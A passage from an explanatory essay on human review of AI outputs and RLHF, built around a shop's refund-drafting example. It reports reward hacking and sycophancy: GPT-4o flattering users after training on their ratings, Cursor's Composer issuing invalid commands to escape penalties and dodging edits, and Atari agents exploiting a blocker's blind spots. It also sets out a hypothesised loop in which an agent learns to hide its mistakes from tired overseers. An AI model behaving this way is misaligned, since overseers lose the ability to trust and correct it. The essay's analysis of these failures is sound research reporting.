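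Zhou cautions that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm 28.3% of the time before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they did no better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

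The Norwegian trial's measurements were planned in advance, which makes it somewhat stronger evidence, but 13 doctors are too few to rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, so their results may not conflict.

### Experiments and real workplaces

A shop's own reviewers may catch far more or less than 44% of errors, because the result of an experiment depends on which errors the researchers choose. Participants in the coding study fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average. A model's own errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, especially after training that rewards answers people find convincing.

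Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Half of the answers in the controlled study of Magentic-UI were wrong, as were half of the recommendations in the altered set in the 2025 medical trial. At the refund desk, one draft in 25 is wrong. If attention fades after a run of correct outputs, reviewers there might catch a smaller share of errors than participants who see one every few minutes.

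Study participants also differ from professional reviewers. Those in the coding study were between 19 and 35, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes", so there was no need to put in as much effort. Professionals whose mistakes affect real customers may take more care, but they may also tire from reviewing drafts for hours every day, while participants usually do only one session. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

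### Ways to catch more errors

The shop could measure its own catch rate by planting wrong drafts in the review queue. The software would have to keep any that a reviewer approved from reaching a customer. Planted drafts would also give reviewers feedback, which they rarely get otherwise because a customer who is wrongly refused may never complain.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. More of their checks exposed the defect, and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from learning that the tasks contained traps. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a new analysis of 74 earlier experiments,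 also identifies feedback combined with explanations from the AI as a promising way to improve joint results. Neither source shows whether the benefit would last through months of routine review.

Another approach is to have reviewers reach their own decision before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it first. However, Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered first and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Doctors using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

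Deciding first could still be useful because it exposes disagreement. If the reviewer has read the kettle message and recorded "approve", the software can hold back a draft refusal and make her resolve the difference. But she has then done much of the work the model was supposed to save her.

Showing reviewers more information has had mixed results. *AI Consilium* also mentions an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The new display for Magentic-UI made people more confident but not much more accurate. A warning about a particular case may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians were given ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained planted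 errors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating based on the average judgement of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because that group saw both cues together, their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light can also miss an error if the other models fail to detect it. If none of them had information about the shop's exception for damaged goods, they might all rate the false refusal as correct, and the light would be green.

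Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Both recommendations follow from what researchers know about fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues present them as proposals and did not test them.

A second reviewer would help less than if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. With unrelated misses, two people who each catch 44% of errors would together catch 69% (1 − 0.56²). Suppose instead that half the errors are as hard to catch as those in the worst coding task, where one reviewer catches 8%, and half are as easy as those in the best, where one reviewer catches 75%. One reviewer would then catch about 42% of all errors, and two would catch 55%.

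Finally, the shop could review fewer drafts and spend longer on each, though the evidence that this would help is indirect. In the coding study, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time went into making the fix. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts switch to a wrong answer more often, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure.

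Whether the shop would gain depends on how well it chooses which drafts to review. Suppose it reviews only 300 of the 1,000, and these contain 30 of the 40 errors. If the extra time raises the catch rate to 70%, reviewers catch 21 errors instead of 18. If the catch rate stays at 44%, they catch only 13. In both cases, if the false alarm rate stays at 10%, they question 27 correct drafts instead of 96.

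## Systems that have one, both or neither

RLHF and review can each reduce the number of wrong replies that customers receive, and a shop can use either without the other.

### The same 1,000 drafts

Suppose the shop's model gets 100 of every 1,000 refund drafts wrong before RLHF and 40 wrong after. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong drafts and reject 5% of the correct ones. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real shop's could be very different.

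| Arrangement | Wrong drafts written | Wrong drafts sent | All drafts sent | Share of sent drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Review only | 100 | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| RLHF only | 40 | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Both | 40 | 16 | 928 | 1.7% |

With review only, the reviewers hold back 60 wrong drafts and 45 correct ones. The shop sends the other 895, of which 40 are wrong. With RLHF only, it sends all 1,000, and again 40 are wrong. The percentage of sent drafts that are wrong differs because review leaves 105 customers waiting for staff to reply. If staff get all of those replies right, 4% of customers receive a wrong reply under either arrangement.

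The two arrangements differ more when conditions change. If the reviewers go on strike and the shop sends every draft anyway, the number of wrong replies rises from 40 to 100 with review only, and from 16 to 40 with both. With RLHF only, it stays at 40, because RLHF has already changed the model's weights. But if the shop extends its returns limit from thirty days to sixty, reviewers can apply the new limit the same morning, while the model may keep drafting refusals under the old limit until someone changes its instructions or retrains it.

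The figure of 16 for both together is right only if reviewers still catch 60% of errors after training, which may be too optimistic. Suppose that half of the original 100 errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and that reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which averages 60%. If RLHF removes all 50 easy errors and only 10 of the hard ones, reviewers catch 12 of the remaining 40 and send 28 instead of 16. This could well happen, since labellers can only mark down the errors they notice, and reviewers are likely to notice the same ones.

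### RLHF without review: chatbots on voting

When someone asks ChatGPT how to register to vote, nobody at OpenAI reads the answer before it appears, but human feedback has shaped the model that writes it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models first on ideal answers written by people or other models, then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. Anthropic also uses people's choices between outputs to train Claude.

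Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

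Claude did worst of the three products for which Gardner gives separate figures on these questions. About a third of its answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. According to NPR's report on the test in November 2026, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version.

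A separate test in September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead people about voting. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

Neither test shows how much RLHF helped or harmed accuracy, because neither compared the same model with and without it. A chatbot may give a wrong answer because it found an old web page. But the gap between Claude and ChatGPT suggests that a voter can't infer much about a chatbot's accuracy from its training on human preferences. A labeller who preferred a clear answer about registration last year could not have checked a deadline that officials set this year, but an election official who read the chatbot's answer before it went out could have.

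The person who checks a chatbot's answer is usually the one who asked for it. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes and recommend checking important information, which makes the user an overseer as well. This is a weak safeguard for questions about voting rules. Someone who asks for the registration deadline probably doesn't know it, so an answer that is off by a week may look reasonable. They can check the election office's website, but if they have to do that every time, they have little need for the chatbot.

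### Review without RLHF: scans and translations

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer sometimes use an image classifier, a program that marks parts of a mammogram that may be abnormal. Developers usually train such a classifier by supervised learning, on scans labeled with, for example, whether a later biopsy found cancer. Doctors may supply many of the labels, but nobody ranks the classifier's outputs, and there is no reward model. Some newer systems use language models to draft whole radiology reports, and developers could train those with RLHF.

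Baum and Laux use breast screening as an example of a person working with a system without depending on it for her judgement. The classifier flags possible abnormalities, and the radiologist looks at the image herself, considers the patient's history and decides whether to order more tests. Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary intelligence if the person could, in principle, reach the same judgement by independent means, as the radiologist could by reading the scan unaided. Their contrasting example is a surgeon whose augmented-reality display shows structures hidden under tissue and bone. They call this hybrid intelligence because he couldn't form the same judgement without the display.

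The difference matters for review because a reviewer who sees a case only through the system has little basis for contradicting it. Baum and Laux add that this dependence can develop slowly. A clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to think about risk in the system's terms, even when she overrides it. Reviewers who can judge independently also may not do so. All the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could read a mammogram by themselves, but most gave the wrong rating when the suggested one was wrong.

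Machine translation in American healthcare is a case where the law requires review. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which applies to the health programmes and activities of "covered entities", broadly those that receive federal health funding. If such an organisation uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

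- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A hospital that uses machine translation for a patient's discharge instructions would therefore need a translator to check the result. If the translation has dropped the "not" from "do not take with alcohol", the translator can restore it before the patient goes home. The rule also bars organisations from relying on staff who aren't qualified to communicate with these patients, so the hospital can't ask a receptionist who only speaks some Spanish.

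The requirement applies when a text is important or difficult, however accurate the translation system is, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying a better system. This avoids the main weakness of routing by confidence, because a translator sees the discharge instructions even if the system reports high confidence. The rule sets no minimum for review time or the share of errors caught, although regulators judging compliance consider how effective an organisation's written language procedures are.

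A hospital in this position may have review without RLHF, or both, depending on its software. A conventional translation system again uses supervised learning, training on large collections of texts paired with human translations, so a hospital that uses one has only review. If the hospital uses a general chatbot instead, RLHF has probably shaped the translation too, and the hospital has both, but the same rule applies.

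### Neither: an ordinary spam filter

An ordinary spam filter learns from messages people have marked as spam or legitimate. One classic type compares how often each word appears in the two groups. If "winner" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, finding it in a new message multiplies the odds of spam by 50. The filter combines the evidence from all the words and moves the message to the spam folder if the probability of spam is high enough.

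The filter sorts the message within moments, and nobody checks that decision before it takes effect. A wrongly blocked invoice may sit in the folder for weeks unless the recipient looks there and retrieves it.

The spam filter still relies heavily on human judgement, since people supplied the original labels and the mail service may learn from each click on "not spam". But a label records which group a message belongs to, not which of two outputs somebody prefers. A company could truthfully advertise that its filter "learns from human feedback" even though the filter has neither RLHF nor a review step.

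### Both: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A coding agent can have both RLHF and human review of single actions. Its developers train the underlying model partly on human preferences, and the agent asks its user for permission before deleting a file. People can also review a whole model version before release. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings and had experts try it. The company launched the update despite doubts from some of them and withdrew it within days.

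#### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For the next one, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of users' feedback, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

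A thumbs-down is a useful signal because it usually means something has gone wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. The new version became markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

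Suppose, for example, that a customer admits she dropped her kettle and asks whether she can still get a refund. The honest answer is no, and the agreeable one is yes. The main signal scores the honest answer 1.0 and the agreeable one 0.4, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply's reward | Agreeable reply's reward |
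|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply, but with equal weights, training favours the agreeable one.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, but this one would have learned from ratings of single answers. He thinks it was probably too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards optimises whichever is easiest to raise. OpenAI's account fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

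Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. For example, someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes her side, while a labeller with no stake in the quarrel may find the same answer one-sided.

#### Why review did not stop it

Before launch, OpenAI ran the updated model on sets of prepared questions, checked it for specific safety risks, and gave it to a small number of users to see how they responded. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks".

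The model generally did well on the prepared questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it hadn't asked the testers to look for it and had no launch test that measured it. The company therefore had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against the favourable results. It relied on the results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

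The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and users' comments that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm without changing any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

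Part of the problem was that user approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was good enough to launch. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find out whether it has learned to please them too much. The experts' judgement was more independent, and they did notice something, but they could only advise and had no power to block a launch that the figures supported.

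OpenAI's account describes one occasion when testers' vague doubts proved right, but this doesn't mean developers should always follow their testers' instincts. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in some way, and that it is hard to tell whether the oddness matters. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine, so readers can't calculate the testers' false alarm rate from its account.

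OpenAI said that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes strengthen release approval, but they don't have a person check ChatGPT's responses before users see them. Restoring the old version in April could not undo the advice that the new one had already given.

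### What the law asks

RLHF satisfies neither of European law's two main provisions on human involvement in automated decisions. One is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

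Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and hundreds of labellers compared sample decisions during its training. Their judgements affected the model's general tendencies, but none of them has considered the current application. The decision is therefore as automated as it would have been without them. It would be less automated if a loan officer examined the application and could change the outcome.

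Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. A lender therefore can't assume that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply just because an employee receives the score and writes the letter.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, while those systems are in use. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement: overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene or override when necessary. A labeller can't do any of this for a system that is already running, and she may have finished her work before an employer bought it.

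Baum and Laux argue that Articles 22 and 14 require different things. Article 22 is usually read as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, and its wording might allow approval without any real review. They read Article 14 as requiring a person who is prepared for the task, watches the system and can step in to reduce its risks substantially.

The same person can take part in a process and oversee it, but Baum and Laux warn that these roles conflict. A recruiter who has to approve each rejection before hiring can continue may lose the distance she needs to question the process. They suggest adding other layers of oversight. Someone who isn't involved in individual decisions could look for patterns across hundreds of them, and someone else could check that the company is following the law.

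Article 22 already applies, but the EU has postponed Article 14 along with other rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, made the change. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

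The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Companies building high-risk systems therefore still lack most of the standards that would help them show they comply.

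### Could better training make review unnecessary?

If reviewers exist to catch a model's mistakes, a model that makes fewer should need fewer reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues present this argument as an objection to their own view. On this argument, the need for vigilant oversight will diminish as systems become better aligned with what people want, and training on preferences is the long-term solution.

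The refund figures partly support this view. Before RLHF, reviewers catch 60 errors in the 50 hours they take to check 1,000 drafts, or one every 50 minutes. After RLHF, they catch 24, or about one every two hours. If further training left only one wrong draft in 1,000, they would catch one error every 83 hours, while rejecting about one correct draft an hour. The shop would probably stop reviewing routine refunds long before errors became that rare.

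Mitchell and colleagues reply that this confidence in training depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because an agent that adapts to many users will meet conflicting needs, and some failures follow from that flexibility. This is a good answer to anyone who expects review to disappear altogether, but it is less convincing for a single, narrow task. The shop can stop checking refunds on $15 mugs once the model's remaining errors cost less than the review, even if the model isn't perfect.

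A second version of the claim is that preference training can protect oversight itself. If a model writes summaries that hide its mistakes, people can rate those summaries badly, and training will discourage them. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people often prefer fluent, confident and agreeable answers, even when these make them less sceptical. A model trained on such preferences could become harder to oversee as its ratings improved. Mitchell and colleagues would accept preference training as part of oversight only if developers used an independent measure to check whether people's approval was deserved.

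The GPT-4o update supports this reply, since adding a signal of user approval made the model worse in a way that users' ratings did not show. But OpenAI's main reward signal had been limiting the same fault, so the update is better evidence against relying on users' ratings than against training in general. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers are moving towards AI feedback because it is cheaper, which makes it harder to rely on human feedback as the correction.

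None of this supports review if the review is poor. Mitchell and colleagues themselves stress that having an overseer does not mean having reliable oversight. If the shop's reviewers approve every draft, adding them to a trained model takes 50 hours and leaves the same 40 wrong replies. Review can even do harm if it becomes a reason to neglect training. Suppose the shop skips RLHF because it trusts its reviewers, and they catch 44% of errors, as participants did with the planted scores in the teaching-video experiment. Customers then receive 56 wrong replies, compared with 40 under RLHF alone.

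Mitchell and colleagues' remedy is to measure review and improve it. An organisation can watch for reviewers who approve as often as before but in less and less time, or who stop opening the evidence when the stakes rise. It can also drop targets that reward speed and stop people from reviewing outputs whose approval benefits them. These measurements can mislead, because faster approvals may mean only that the drafts have become simpler, and a reviewer who knows that the software is timing her can wait ten seconds before she clicks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

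A reviewer's value depends largely on whether they know something the model doesn't. If only experienced staff know about the exception for damaged goods, one of them can correct a refusal that further training by uninformed labellers wouldn't fix. Once the shop writes the exception into the model's instructions and lets the model see the customer's photograph, the reviewer has less to add. A translator checking discharge instructions may keep her advantage for longer, because she can ask the doctor to clarify an ambiguous sentence.

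Article 22 requires human involvement in some decisions, however accurate the model is. A bank whose model never misjudged a loan would still need a person involved in the decision, unless one of the exceptions applied.

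## When review decisions are used for training

A reviewer who rejects a draft protects one customer. If the shop later trains its model on the rejection, that decision also affects the replies other customers receive.

### One rejection, several uses

Suppose the reviewer rejects the draft that refuses a refund on the cracked kettle and writes a correct reply herself. Her rejection is validation because it stops the draft from being sent. The stored record of the case also becomes training data only if the shop goes on to train a model with it.

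| What the shop does with the record | Does it change the weights? | What this is |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in case the customer complains | No | Validation only |
| Adds the exception for damaged goods to the model's prompt or policy database | No | A change to the system, without training |
| Trains the model to imitate the reviewer's reply | Yes | Supervised learning |
| Trains a reward model to prefer her reply to the draft, then uses its scores in reinforcement learning | Yes | RLHF |
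| Uses her rejection directly as a negative reward | Yes | Reinforcement learning from human decisions, without a reward model |

Changing the prompt would probably be the fastest way to fix the kettle reply. The simplest kind of training is to have the model imitate the reviewer's reply, but this ignores the draft she rejected. GitHub had this problem with the model that suggests edits in Copilot, its coding assistant. Examples of good edits taught the model what to produce but could not explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning with a grader that scores the model's suggestions.

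A single review screen can collect records for several of these uses. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer support system at Airbnb where a language model assists human staff. The staff choose between two suggested replies, adopt or decline a suggestion and explain why, mark whether the system found relevant background material, and report gaps in that material. The choices between replies could be used to train a reward model, while someone could fill a gap just by writing a new help article.

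In a pilot with staff in the United States, this shortened the time between rounds of retraining from months to weeks. The helpfulness of replies rose by 8.4%, and staff adopted suggestions 4.5% more often. The adoption figure is weak evidence by itself, because adoption decisions were also among the signals used to improve the system. Staff may adopt more suggestions because the suggestions are better or because they are more persuasive.

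### Learning from a person who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used the same human decisions both to prevent harm and to train a system. Their AI agents learned Atari games by trial and error. The researchers declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked it and substituted a safe one.

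The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action, which made it less likely to choose that action again. The software recorded every situation and whether the overseer had stepped in. The researchers used these records to train a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. This resembles RLHF, but the Blocker learned from interventions rather than comparisons, and it mainly served to stop actions.

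Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in Pong or Space Invaders with it. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped completely. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. The researchers concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided catastrophes, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to avoid them. Large language models differ greatly from these small agents, but the shop should not assume that training a model on the rejection of a false refusal will permanently prevent that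 refusal from returning.

#### Mistakes in the records

In Road Runner, an agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. The agent then happened on a position at the very top of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

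Saunders and colleagues found labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels had such a large effect because the agent's training rewarded it for finding whatever the Blocker missed.

#### The cost of rare errors

The overseer's time depends on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic:

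time needed = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). If the agent had already been cautious, attempting only one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

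The refund desk has the same problem. If one draft in 25 is wrong, reviewers must read 3,000 drafts to see 120 wrong ones, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding 120 would take 6,000 hours, even if reviewers caught every error. Review therefore produces fewer useful corrections per hour as the model improves.

Robotics researchers still train on human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two such methods. RLIF treats the moment a person takes control as a negative reward, so it can learn from a takeover even if the person's movements were clumsy. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections and trains on them. *UniIntervene++* adds an agent that learns when to intervene and what to do, much like the Blocker. A person can still take over in an emergency.

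### Training on users' accept and reject decisions

The code editor Cursor applies the idea on a far larger scale. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which enters the code only if the programmer presses the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains on these decisions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor doesn't need to pay labellers.

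In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

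This kind of training needs fresh decisions about the current model's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model, announced in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The improvement came mostly from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Jackson and colleagues give no figures on whether the accepted code was correct.

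By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for serious regressions. In a comparison with the previous version, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit survives is probably a better measure of quality than whether the user initially accepts it, because the user has had time to run the code and find mistakes.

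### What the records leave out

Review records cover only the outputs that somebody reviewed, and a model trained on them can learn to exploit the gaps. Cursor's coding model, Composer, sometimes issues commands to other software, such as to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid commands as failures.

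Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

The shop could create the same problem by holding only refusals for review. Suppose it penalises the model for every refusal a reviewer rejects and gives no reward or penalty for anything else. Replies that grant a refund go out without review, so the model can avoid every penalty by granting every request. The shop would refund customers for kettles they had dropped themselves, while its records showed reviewers rejecting fewer replies.

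Silence is also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an experimental coding assistant that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The user may dislike the suggestion, but she may also be answering the phone. Even a deliberate rejection can have little to do with the draft's quality. If a customer withdraws her request while the draft is awaiting review, the reviewer will cancel a good reply. Asking for a reason, as Airbnb's system does, helps separate these cases.

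#### Hurried approvals

In training data, a hurried approval counts as much as a careful one. Suppose the shop turns the reviewers' decisions on 1,000 drafts into training labels, using the catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% from the teaching-video experiment. It also treats every flagged draft as rejected:

| Label | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts | Share of labels that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
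| Approved | 864 | 22 | 2.5% |
| Rejected | 96 | 18 | 84% |

The approvals look fairly reliable, but only because most drafts were correct to begin with. The rejections are much worse training data because they would mostly teach the model to avoid correct drafts. If reviewers approve the correct drafts on a second look, the shop should train on that later decision.

Training on wrongly approved examples can make a model worse. *ContextRL* (2026) tested this with answers from a model that works with images and text. The researchers built training sets of 50,000 examples, mixing good answers with ones that an automatic check had accepted despite errors in the reasoning. As the share of flawed answers rose from zero to 30%, performance fell on most tests, most clearly on mathematical reasoning. A model that learns from a hurried human reviewer's approvals faces a similar problem.

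Collecting more decisions does not help if tiredness pushes them in the same direction. Suppose reviewers approve the false kettle refusal 20% of the time when alert and 80% of the time when tired, and make half their decisions in each state, so the average approval rate is 50%. With more data, the shop would estimate that average more precisely, but the estimate would get no closer to the alert reviewers' 20%.

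Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about labellers. They note that preference datasets seldom record labellers' workload, breaks or how long they have been working, so developers usually can't check for the effect. They present it as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it, but have not measured its size.

Reviewers may not be able to correct the records from memory either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared pieces of text, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A shop that asks reviewers to confirm last month's decisions might therefore get confident agreement with wrong labels. In a separate test, Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. Selecting the answers it scored highest was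 then no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept rising.

### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor review and training on approvals could reinforce each other. Their proposed loop works like this:

1. A person who oversees an AI agent gets tired or loses track of what it is doing.
2. She approves its plans quickly, especially if the explanations are fluent.
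3. Developers treat her approvals as evidence of success and train the agent to get more of them.
4. The agent produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim.
5. These give her less reason to look closely, so her review gets worse.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval but want correct actions that someone has examined carefully. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its overseer rarely checks for, and choose explanations or timing that keep the overseer from noticing its mistakes.

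The loop could start even if reviewers never tired, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop's model makes 40 errors in 1,000 drafts. Twenty are clumsy, and reviewers catch 75% of them. The other 20 are polished, and reviewers catch 25%. The reviewers therefore catch 20 errors and approve the other 20, of which five are clumsy and 15 are polished. If the next version also makes 40 errors, but in the same proportions as the approved ones, ten will be clumsy and 30 polished. Reviewers will then catch only 15, even though they are working as carefully as before.

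Training on the 20 errors they caught might also reduce the total number of errors, and the shop could still benefit overall. The effect of the loop depends on which change is larger.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loop could happen, but they did not test this by following overseers and an agent through repeated rounds of training. Independent evidence supports parts of the argument. Experiments on automation bias show that people accept wrong suggestions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that training on users' approval can make a model too agreeable. But neither shows that training on tired reviewers' approvals makes later reviewers worse.

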